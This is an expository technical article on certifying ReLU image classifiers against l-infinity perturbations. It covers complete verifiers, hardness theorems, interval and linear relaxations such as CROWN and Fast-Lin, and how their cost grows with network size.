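# Linear and convex relaxation certificates for ReLU networks: why they scale poorly and how this limits certified training

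## What a robustness certificate has to prove, and why exact proofs are expensive

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's prediction. Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, described an arms race in which attackers broke many of the defence papers at one machine-learning conference before the reviewing was over. Surviving known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will survive new ones. A certificate covers every change up to a stated size, including changes that no attacker has tried.

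Most work on robustness certificates concerns ReLU networks, which are common and mathematically simple, and the certified networks have stayed small. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of methods for training networks whose robustness can be proved, uses a seven-layer network for its main experiments, in line with the recent literature. Certified networks may be small because the proofs take too long to compute, because the bounds in the proofs are too loose, or because training against those bounds works poorly. All three difficulties depend on what a certificate has to prove.

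### The verification problem

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A ReLU network computes the scores by alternating two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, and the ReLU then replaces every negative entry with zero. With ẑ for the values before a ReLU and z for the values after it,

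ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ,  zᵢ = max(0, ẑᵢ),

starting from z₁ = x and stopping at the last ẑ, which holds the scores. Convolutional layers are linear too, so they fit the same scheme.

In nearly all work on certified ReLU networks, the set of perturbed inputs to guard against is the l-infinity ball around x, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most the perturbation radius ε. This ball is a box, so each pixel can move up or down by as much as ε, independently of the others.

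The margin is the score of the true class minus the score of a rival class, and the prediction holds as long as every margin is positive. Certification is therefore a minimisation problem, in which one looks for the smallest margin in the ball for each rival class. If all these minima are positive, no allowed change can alter the prediction. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) state the problem in this form in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, and Wong and Kolter solve one such minimisation for each rival class.

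Testing individual inputs cannot prove that a network is robust. The ball around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, about 10²³⁶, and even checking them all would not be enough, because the worst input may not lie at a corner.

### Datasets and radii

Most of the results use four image-classification datasets. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

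| Dataset | Images | Numbers per input | Classes | Usual radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | photographs, 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 1/255 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | photographs, 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 1,000 | 1/255 |

The MNIST radii are much larger because its pixels are nearly all black or white, and a digit stays legible under changes that would ruin a photograph. The datasets also differ greatly in difficulty. With standard training, Mao and colleagues' seven-layer network correctly classified 99.50% of test images on MNIST, 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and only 47.96% on TinyImageNet, so certified accuracy on TinyImageNet starts from a much lower baseline.

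### Bounds from both sides

A robustness certificate requires a sound verifier, meaning one that never declares an input safe when the ball around it contains an adversarial example. A complete verifier can also settle every input, given enough time, by finding either a proof of safety or an adversarial example. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, trace the difference between complete and incomplete verifiers to the set of outputs each considers. A complete verifier considers exactly the outputs the network can produce from the ball, while an incomplete one considers a larger, simpler set that contains them. If no point in the larger set changes the prediction, then no input in the ball does either, so the proof is valid. But a point that does change the prediction may not correspond to any input in the ball, so the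 verifier can't tell whether the original input is safe. This is why Wong and Kolter's method catches every adversarial example within the radius but also flags some safe inputs.

Each input has a true safe radius, the distance to its nearest adversarial example, and a certified radius, the largest ε for which a given method succeeds. The certified radius never exceeds the true one, and the gap between them measures how far the method falls short. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues computed the true radius exactly and found that the best certified radius from incomplete methods was less than half of it. These networks had not been trained to suit the verifiers, which makes the comparison harsh on those methods. For larger networks, the true radius is usually too hard to compute, so researchers use an attack to find an upper bound. The standard attack is projected gradient descent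 (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's loss and clips it back into the ball. Salman and colleagues found that the smallest successful PGD attack lay at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, on networks with and without robust training. Weak proofs and weak attacks both widen this gap, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell how much each contributes.

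The usual measure on a test set is certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a fixed radius. Certified error is the remaining share. The true worst-case error is the share of images that the network misclassifies either as given or after some allowed change. Certified error is an upper bound on it, because some uncertified images are safe. The error under attack is a lower bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples.

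Tjeng and colleagues used a complete verifier to determine, for every MNIST test image, whether a small convolutional network was robust within a given radius. They did this for several radii, using a separate network for each, all with the same architecture and trained with Wong and Kolter's method.

| Radius | Ordinary test error | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Earlier certified error |
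|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At radius 0.1, PGD missed 27 vulnerable images out of 10,000, while the earlier certificate failed to certify 144 safe images. Both gaps widen with the radius, and the certificate's gap is larger than PGD's in every row, even though training had optimised these networks for that certificate.

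### On and off

ReLUs make an exact answer hard to compute. A unit whose input is positive passes it on unchanged (the unit is on), and a unit whose input is negative outputs zero (it is off). Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a single linear function, and the network inputs that produce this pattern of states form a region with flat sides. Minimising a linear function over such a region is a linear program, which computers solve routinely, but there can be too many patterns to solve one for each.

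A toy network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, one ReLU unit, and the margin 2.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂). When the unit is off, the margin is 2.5. When it is on, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which falls to its minimum of 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The margin is positive in both cases, so the prediction is safe. With k units, this kind of proof needs up to 2ᵏ cases.

Many units can be left out of this count because they are always on or always off within the ball. Pre-activation bounds can identify these units. They are a lower bound l and an upper bound u on a unit's value before the ReLU, and they hold throughout the ball. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off. If l < 0 < u, the unit may be on or off and is called an unstable neuron. Here k is the number of unstable neurons, which depends on the image and the radius as well as the network.

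Tjeng and colleagues pass the remaining choices to a solver for mixed-integer programs, optimisation problems in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. Each unstable neuron receives one such variable a, together with four constraints:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces z = 0, and setting a = 1 forces z = ẑ, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. The solver searches over the values of a and discards groups of cases when a bound shows that none of them can change the result.

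How much the solver can discard depends heavily on l and u. The small network at radius 0.1 had about 121 unstable neurons per image, which allows 2¹²¹ patterns, more than 10³⁶. Yet the solver explored an average of about two search-tree nodes per image, with a median of zero. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated l and u over all valid images instead of over the small ball around each image, the average rose to about 650 nodes and the mean time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

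Proof time can also increase with the radius. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an earlier complete verifier and tested it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose networks have only 300 ReLUs each. For one of the five inputs examined, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1. A wider ball leaves more neurons unstable, which probably accounts for much of the increase.

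### Two hardness theorems

Katz and colleagues proved that the following problem is NP-complete: given a ReLU network and a list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, decide whether any input satisfies them all. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check. The standard assumption that P ≠ NP means that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly. If it is true, the NP-complete ones are among them, and no fast algorithm can avoid the search for every network.

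The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each clause in the puzzle joins three true-or-false statements with "or", and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the clauses, and the verifier has to determine whether the sum can reach the number of clauses, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

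Real inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof needs an extra component to keep them near 0 or 1. As printed, this component also allows values in the middle, since an input of one half gives an output of 0, which is within the permitted range. The theorem still holds, because requiring the output to equal its maximum fixes the problem by forcing every input to be exactly 0 or 1. The proof also constrains several outputs together, while robustness concerns one margin at a time. A few more ReLUs can add up the violations of those constraints into a single score, so the same difficulty applies to robustness in an l-infinity ball.

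Even approximating the true safe radius is hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can return a certified radius and guarantee that the true one is at most (1 − o(1)) ln n times as large for networks with n neurons. Here o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The constant deserves some caution, because n in the proof counts the elements of the problem on which the proof is based, and the resulting network has more units than that.

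This theorem is narrower than the first. It covers networks with a single output and measures a perturbation by the l1 distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the coordinates. The proof depends on this choice of distance. Weng and colleagues start from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element. Each set becomes one input of the network, and selecting a set means raising its input from 0 to nearly 1. The output turns positive only when the selected sets cover every element, so the l1 distance to the nearest adversarial example is roughly the size of the smallest cover. Under the l-infinity distance, raising all the inputs is no larger a perturbation than raising one, so the construction no longer separates small covers from large ones. The theorem therefore does not show that approximation is hard for the l-infinity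 ball.

### What the theorems leave open

Both results are about the worst case, so they rule out a method that is fast and exact on every network. A fast method may still return a valid radius that is smaller than the true one, with no guarantee of how much smaller, and Weng and colleagues present two such algorithms in the same paper as their theorem. Exact methods that are slow in the worst case may still finish quickly on the networks people actually use. One can also train a network to be easy to verify.

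Tjeng and colleagues' timings on MNIST at radius 0.1 bear out this last possibility. The verifier had 1,200 seconds for each image.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, mean | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Wong and Kolter's bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Large convolutional | Wong and Kolter's bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | on PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
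| One hidden layer | a different convex bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The first and third rows describe the same architecture, and changing the training method alone multiplied the time by almost forty. The network with the fewest ReLUs took the longest of the four. The second and fourth rows have similar numbers of unstable neurons but different times, so unstable neurons don't explain everything. The preliminary bounds had already eliminated about seven of the nine rival classes on average for the large convolutional network, but none for the single-layer network.

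Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks, produces networks that resist PGD well but are hard to verify, especially when they are large. Mao and colleagues used PGD attacks at radius 0.1 to train a seven-layer MNIST network with more than ten million parameters. It withstood strong attacks on 98.97% of test images. They then ran a modern complete verifier based on branch and bound, which splits unstable neurons into their on and off cases, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. It certified none of the first ten images, though with so few images the true rate could be as high as about a quarter. The same architecture reached a certified accuracy of 98.26% when they instead used certified training, which trains the network on an upper bound of the worst-case loss, in this case computed from simple intervals.

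## How a relaxation turns a ReLU network into a safe radius

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on each margin instead of searching over on and off states, and it certifies the ball if every bound is positive. The methods below all work this way but differ in how much of the relation between the input and each neuron's value they retain.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to bound by hand. Its hidden units receive

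h₁ = x₁ + x₂,  h₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and output y₁ = max(0, h₁) and y₂ = max(0, h₂). The margin is 1 − y₁ − y₂. The original input is (0, 0), where the margin is 1, and the ball lets x₁ and x₂ each range from −ε to ε.

We can find the exact answer by checking four cases. When both units are off, y₁ + y₂ is 0. When one unit is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2ε. When both are on, the x₂ terms cancel and the sum is 2x₁, which is also at most 2ε. The smallest margin in the ball is therefore 1 − 2ε, and the true safe radius is 1/2.

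### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest relaxation stores one interval per neuron. Suppose that every input to a linear layer lies between a known low value and a known high value. A weighted sum of these inputs is smallest when each input with a positive weight takes its low value and each input with a negative weight takes its high value. With W⁺ for the positive entries of W and W⁻ for the negative ones, the interval after the layer is

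new low = W⁺·low + W⁻·high + b,
new high = W⁺·high + W⁻·low + b.

An equivalent form uses the midpoint and half-width of each interval. The midpoints pass through the layer like an ordinary input, and the half-widths are multiplied by |W|, the matrix of absolute weights. Positive and negative weights therefore never cancel in the width.

The ReLU step is simpler. Since max(0, z) never decreases as z grows, the new interval runs from max(0, low) to max(0, high). Repeating the two steps up to the last layer gives interval bound propagation (IBP). In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, a paper on verifying wireless image decoders, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) rank IBP as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods.

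In the example, h₁ and h₂ both lie in [−2ε, 2ε], so y₁ and y₂ both lie in [0, 2ε]. The margin is at least 1 − 2ε − 2ε = 1 − 4ε, which gives a certified radius of 1/4, half the true radius.

Each of these intervals is exact by itself, because y₁ and y₂ each take every value from 0 to 2ε. Adding the intervals gives a loose bound, because it combines the maximum of y₁, which occurs only at the input (ε, ε), with the maximum of y₂, which occurs only at (ε, −ε). These inputs have opposite values of x₂, so y₁ and y₂ can't both equal 2ε at once.

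Over several layers, this error can grow much larger than the true output range. Wong and Kolter compared bounds on a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs, at radius 0.05. The true range of the first output was 1.81 to 1.85. A layer-by-layer bound that let every unit vary independently gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47, more than 600 times as wide. Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation stayed close to the true range.

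### The triangle and its linear program

An interval for a neuron's input and another for its output together allow a rectangle of input-output pairs. The pairs that the ReLU can really produce lie on a bent line. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l and u, this line runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with these three corners, and three inequalities describe it:

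z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l).

Here ẑ and z are again the values before and after the ReLU. The first two inequalities come from the ReLU's flat and rising pieces, extended as lines. The third comes from the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range of ẑ.

The triangle relaxation also follows from the mixed-integer program used for exact verification, where each unstable neuron has a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the exact problem into the triangle relaxation, because some such a satisfies both z ≤ u·a and z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a) if and only if z lies on or below the triangle's upper side.

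Once every unstable ReLU has its triangle, the minimisation becomes a linear program. With x₀ for the original input, Wong and Kolter write it as follows:

minimise the margin, subject to
x₀ − ε ≤ z₁ ≤ x₀ + ε in every coordinate,
ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ at every linear layer,
z = ẑ for neurons that are always on,
z = 0 for neurons that are always off,
the three triangle inequalities for unstable neurons.

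The program includes the values of all neurons as variables, so unlike interval bounds, it keeps the equations that link these values to each other and to the input.

In the example l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper side of each triangle has slope 1/2 and the third inequality reads yⱼ ≤ hⱼ/2 + ε. The margin subtracts y₁ and y₂, so the minimum makes both as large as the triangles allow. This gives

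1 − (h₁/2 + ε) − (h₂/2 + ε) = 1 − 2ε − (h₁ + h₂)/2 = 1 − 2ε − x₁,

because h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. The smallest value is 1 − 3ε, at x₁ = ε, and the certified radius rises to 1/3.

The linear program improves on intervals because the equation h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ prevents the two units from reaching 2ε together. It is still loose because each triangle includes the area between the bent line and the triangle's upper side. At ε = 0.4, for example, the program reaches its minimum of −0.2 at the input (0.4, 0). Both hidden units then receive 0.4, and the triangles allow each to output 0.6. The real ReLUs output 0.4 each, which gives a real margin of 0.2. No input produces the neuron values at the program's minimum, so the program fails to certify a ball that is safe.

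| Method | Largest y₁ + y₂ allowed | Smallest margin allowed | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4ε | 1 − 4ε | 1/4 |
| Triangles | 3ε | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| Exact | 2ε | 1 − 2ε | 1/2 |

Salman and colleagues prove that no convex set around one ReLU can be smaller than its triangle, but their proof treats each neuron separately. In the example, every input satisfies y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2ε. The separate triangles do not imply this inequality, so a relaxation needs a joint constraint on both neurons to enforce it.

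### Carrying lines back to the input

A general-purpose solver is too slow to run on this linear program for every image and every rival class. Linear bound propagation replaces the solver with a few matrix multiplications. It keeps the triangle's upper side but puts a single line through the origin in place of the two lower sides:

αẑ ≤ z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

Any slope α in this range is valid because the line αẑ lies at or below ẑ when ẑ is positive and at or below 0 when ẑ is negative.

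The computation starts at the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. To bound this sum from below, the method replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a weighted sum of the values before the ReLU. Each of these values is in turn a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the method substitutes the linear layer's formula and collects the coefficients. It then treats the previous ReLU layer in the same way, and it continues until only the input remains:

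margin ≥ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + constant, for every x in the ball.

Salman and colleagues stress that, from the second substitution on, the choice between the upper and lower line depends on the sign of the collected coefficient, not just the sign of a single layer's weight. The collected coefficient combines the weights of all later layers.

In the example, both outputs have weight −1 in the margin, so we replace each with its upper line and find that the margin is at least 1 − 2ε − h₁/2 − h₂/2. Substituting h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives x₁ the coefficient −1/2 − 1/2 = −1 and x₂ the coefficient −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. x₂ cancels, which could not happen with intervals, and the bound is again 1 − 2ε − x₁.

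The last step minimises a linear function over the ball. In an l-infinity ball each coordinate moves independently, so the worst input lowers every coordinate with a positive coefficient by ε and raises every coordinate with a negative coefficient by ε. The minimum is

a·x₀ + constant − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

The sum of absolute values is the l1 norm of the coefficients, the dual of the l-infinity norm. In the example, this sum equals 1, and the bound is 1 − 2ε − ε = 1 − 3ε.

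Other perturbation norms change only this last term. For a ball in the lp norm, the lq norm replaces the l1 norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, when p = 1, an attacker has a fixed total change to distribute over all pixels. The worst choice puts all of it on the pixel whose coefficient is largest in absolute value, so the dual norm is that absolute value. Weng and colleagues proved this closed form for ReLU networks, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended it to any activation function that fits between two lines, including sigmoid and tanh.

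In the example, linear bound propagation gives the same bound as the linear program, because the margin subtracts both ReLU outputs and so only the upper sides of the triangles matter. When the margin adds a ReLU's output, the linear program can use both lower sides of the triangle, while linear bound propagation can use only one line as the lower bound.

A single lower line can even give a looser bound than an interval. If a margin adds the output of one unstable neuron, the interval gives that output a lower bound of 0, but a lower line with positive slope α falls to αl, which is negative. The linear program is never looser than intervals computed from the same l and u, because the interval's rectangle contains the triangle. Linear bound propagation has no such guarantee.

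### Bounds for every earlier layer

Each triangle and each upper line requires the bounds l and u for its neuron. These bounds must hold over the whole ball, so finding them is the same kind of problem as bounding the margin. The solution is to work forward through the network, treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output.

In the first hidden layer, the value before each ReLU is a linear function of the input, w·x + b, so its exact bounds are w·x₀ + b plus or minus ε times the l1 norm of w. Interval arithmetic gives the same bounds for this layer. These bounds show which first-layer neurons are unstable and determine the lines that bound their ReLUs. Backward substitution from each second-layer neuron to the input then gives that neuron's l and u. The same procedure bounds each later layer in turn, and finally the margin. Every neuron needs one substitution for its lower bound and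 one for its upper bound, so the preliminary bounds on hidden neurons account for most of the computation in a large network.

The order matters because each layer's lines depend on the bounds of the layers before it. Wong and Kolter note that if l and u are too wide, later layers have to allow for activations that no actual input can produce.

The example shows the effect if 1 − y₁ − y₂ enters another ReLU instead of being the margin. At ε = 0.3, intervals place this value between −0.2 and 1, so the new neuron counts as unstable and needs a relaxation. Backward substitution gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the neuron is on for every input in the ball and its ReLU passes the value on unchanged.

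A verifier that relied on the intervals would give this neuron an upper line from (−0.2, 0) to (1, 1). At the neuron's true minimum input of 0.4, this line allows an output of 0.5 instead of 0.4. The lower bound of 0.1 from backward substitution avoids this error.

Any valid l and u will work, so a method can combine bounds that are fast to compute with slower ones. Salman and colleagues used a slow approach, solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for l and one for u, before solving the final program for each rival class. Faster variants compute l and u by backward substitution and use a solver only for the margin, or use no solver at all.

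### Choosing the lower line

The triangle determines the best upper line but not the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope α = u/(u − l). Salman and colleagues show that DeepZ, another early bounding method, uses the same pair of lines.

Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for speed. When both lines have the same slope, the sign of a coefficient affects only the constant term. Each ReLU layer then multiplies the coefficients by fixed factors: 1 for a neuron that is always on, 0 for one that is always off, and u/(u − l) for an unstable one. The verifier can therefore use one matrix of coefficients for both the lower and upper bounds of a layer, whereas different slopes would require two.

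Wong and Kolter arrived at the same slope using a dual network, a reformulation of the linear program in which each unstable neuron has a free parameter α between 0 and 1. They set α to u/(u − l). In an alternative derivation, this is the largest value that adds no extra term to the bound. Weng and colleagues observed that the two procedures for computing l and u are the same, although one is derived from lines and the other from linear-programming duality.

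CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, and the similar DeepPoly choose the slope separately for each neuron. DeepPoly takes either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. This area is

(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2.

The area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. Slope 1 gives the smaller area when u is larger than −l, meaning the neuron is on over most of its interval, and slope 0 does when u is smaller than −l. Parallel lines enclose an area of −u·l, twice that of the triangle, and the better of the two end slopes never gives a larger area than that. Zhang and colleagues report certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's and attribute most of the gain to this adaptive choice.

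A small area does not guarantee a good bound on the margin. Consider a network with one input x, the original input x = 0, and

margin = max(0, x + 1) − 0.625·max(0, x + 5) + 2.6.

At ε = 2, the first ReLU receives values between −1 and 3 and is unstable, while the second receives values between 3 and 7 and is always on. With h = x + 1, the margin in this ball simplifies to max(0, h) − 0.625h + 0.1, which has a true minimum of 0.1 at h = 0. Replacing the remaining ReLU with the line αh gives the lower bound (α − 0.625)h + 0.1, which has to hold for all h from −1 to 3.

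| Lower side of the relaxation | Area of the relaxation | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both lower sides of the triangle | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Slope 1, smallest area for one line | 2 | −0.275 |
| Slope 0.75, parallel to the upper line | 3 | −0.025 |
| Slope 0.625, best for this margin | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Slope 0 | 6 | −1.775 |

The slope with the smallest area and the parallel slope both fail to certify the ball. The slope that succeeds has a larger area than either. It works because it exactly cancels the term −0.625h from another neuron. The best slope therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output, so a rule based only on l and u cannot find it reliably.

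*Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a fast gradient-based procedure for tightening the linear bounds, now known as alpha-CROWN. It computes how the bound on the margin changes with each slope, adjusts the slopes to raise the bound, and projects any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back into it. In the one-input network, lowering the slope from 0.75 raises the bound by the same amount until the slope reaches 0.625, where the bound is exact. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time, although stopping early gives a looser bound.

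If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes α give the same bound as the linear program, which follows from Wong and Kolter's dual formulation. Gradient steps can therefore approach that bound without a solver. In the algorithm as Le and colleagues describe it, each step also recomputes every layer's pre-activation bounds with the current slopes. Better slopes can thus tighten l and u as well, which shrinks the triangles. Each step requires a full round of backward substitutions, whereas CROWN and Fast-Lin need only one round in total.

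### Searching for the largest radius

To measure certified accuracy at a fixed radius, a verifier computes the bound once per rival class and checks whether it is positive. Finding an image's certified radius requires a search over ε. At ε = 0, the ball contains only the original input, and the bound equals the actual margin. As ε grows, more neurons become unstable and the lines move further from the ReLUs, which lowers the bound until it reaches zero.

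Weng and colleagues search for the radius by bisection. The search starts with one radius at which the bound is positive and another at which it is not, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half where the sign changes. Ten steps narrow a range of 0.4 to about 0.0004. The pre-activation bounds depend on ε, so every test repeats the whole computation from the first layer. The search yields one radius per rival class, and the smallest is the certified radius of the image.

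Bounding the margin directly gives a larger radius than bounding the two class scores separately. A term that appears in both scores cancels from the margin. If that term varies by 5 in either direction over the ball, separate bounds combine its lowest value in the true class's score with its highest value in the rival's, which makes the lower bound on the margin 10 lower. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the rival class's last-layer weights from the true class's before starting the backward substitution.

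Wong and Kolter search for the radius with Newton's method, which uses the slope of the bound with respect to ε to predict where the bound will reach zero. The search takes five or six steps per image. In the two-ReLU example, one step is enough because the bound 1 − 3ε is a straight line in ε. They found that correctly classified MNIST images had a certified radius of about 0.007 on a network with standard training and about 0.1 on a network trained against their bound at radius 0.1.

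Both searches assume that the bound falls steadily as ε grows, and Wong and Kolter state that their certificate has this property. The property holds for the linear program, since a larger ball only enlarges the set of allowed values. It can fail with parallel lines, because the slope of the lower line changes with ε. In the one-input network above, the parallel-line bound is 0.1 at ε = 1, −0.025 at ε = 2 and 0.1 again at ε = 4, where the slope is 0.625. Bisection between 1 and 2 would stop near 1.46, although the method can certify a radius of 4. The radius it finds is still safe, because a positive bound at any radius proves that the whole ball is safe.

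Rounding is a more serious concern because it can invalidate a proof. At the edge of the certified radius the bound is close to zero, so a small numerical error can change its sign. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out that most verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks use rounded floating-point numbers. They cite researchers who exploited numerical error to refute robustness claims. DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding in their own calculations. George and colleagues go further and implement interval and CROWN-style bounds inside the proof assistant Lean, where the same definition of the network is used both to run it and to check the certificate.

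Weng and colleagues measured on MNIST how much each simplification shrinks the certified radius. They averaged the radii over 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen rival class. The exact values come from the complete verifier Reluplex, which could handle only the smallest networks.

| Layers × neurons per layer | Fast-Lin | Tightest linear program run | Exact | Smallest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
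| 2 × 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 × 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | not feasible | 0.1291 |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | not feasible | 0.1484 |

Replacing the solver with parallel lines reduced the certified radius by 3 to 9%. The relaxation itself reduced it far more. On the two smallest networks, the exact radius was 2.4 and 2.8 times what the linear program could certify. Choosing better lines can recover only the 3 to 9% loss, unless it also tightens the pre-activation bounds that the triangles depend on.

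## What the bounds cost in time and memory as networks grow

Bounding each ReLU with lines instead of using a solver makes it practical to compute bounds for networks with a few thousand neurons. The time and memory needed still grow much faster than those needed to run the network, because every hidden neuron needs its own bounds.

### Counting multiplications

In a fully connected network with L weight matrices, each n by n, a forward pass runs the network on one input by multiplying a vector by each matrix in turn, which takes Ln² multiplications. Interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that working with midpoints and half-widths takes two matrix products per layer, instead of the four needed with low and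 high values.

Linear bound propagation carries whole matrices instead of vectors. To bound the n neurons that the m-th weight matrix feeds, it starts with n rows of n coefficients and multiplies this block by each of the m − 1 earlier weight matrices. Each of these products takes n³ multiplications. Adding up all layers gives

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1))·n³ = L(L − 1)n³/2,

which is about L²n³/2 for a deep network. Multiplying by the slopes of the lines adds only n² per step and hardly matters. The count is for Fast-Lin. CROWN and DeepPoly take twice as many.

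| Weight matrices L | Width n | Forward pass | Intervals | Linear bounds for every layer | Linear bounds ÷ forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5 million | 10 million | 10 billion | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 million | 20 million | 45 billion | 4,500 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20 million | 40 million | 190 billion | 9,500 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 40 million | 80 million | 360 billion | 9,000 |

The ratio in the last column is (L − 1)n/2, half the number of hidden neurons. Each neuron needs its own pass back to the input, and on average that pass covers half the network. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the computation needed for linear bounds by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four.

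Suppose that the network with L = 10 and n = 1,000 has ten outputs, one per class. Carrying the nine margins back to the input then takes 81 million multiplications, while doing the same for the hidden neurons takes 36 billion. Computing l and u with intervals and using lines only for the margins reduces the total to about 100 million, or 11 forward passes. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this combination as CROWN-IBP. Its pre-activation bounds are wider, which makes the triangles larger.

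The amount of computation also depends on how many neurons are unstable. With parallel lines, a verifier can do the same computation from front to back, as Wong and Kolter do, by sending one vector through the network for each input coordinate and starting another at each unstable neuron. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the input vectors take 9 billion multiplications, and the vectors started at neurons add another 36 billion if every neuron is unstable. If only a tenth are unstable, the total falls from 45 billion to 12.6 billion.

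The part of the computation that depends on the input size remains even if every neuron is stable. It requires 784 vectors for an MNIST image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, a common size for ImageNet. Wong and Kolter called the computation "completely infeasible" for ImageNet and suggested compressing the input or using random projections, which estimate the required sums from a few random vectors.

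### Linear programs for every neuron

Solving linear programs for l and u gives the tightest pre-activation bounds that the triangles allow, but it takes much more computation. The network with L = 10 and n = 1,000 requires two programs for each unstable neuron in the eight hidden layers after the first, or up to 16,000 per image.

Each program includes every layer before its neuron. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, that means 8,000 earlier neurons and eight million weights. Reading each program's weights once would take 72 billion operations in total, more than the number of multiplications needed for linear bounds, and a solver normally goes over the weights many times. Salman and colleagues' experiments with linear programs took about 22 CPU-years. Semidefinite relaxations, which can be tighter than linear ones, also take a lot of computation.

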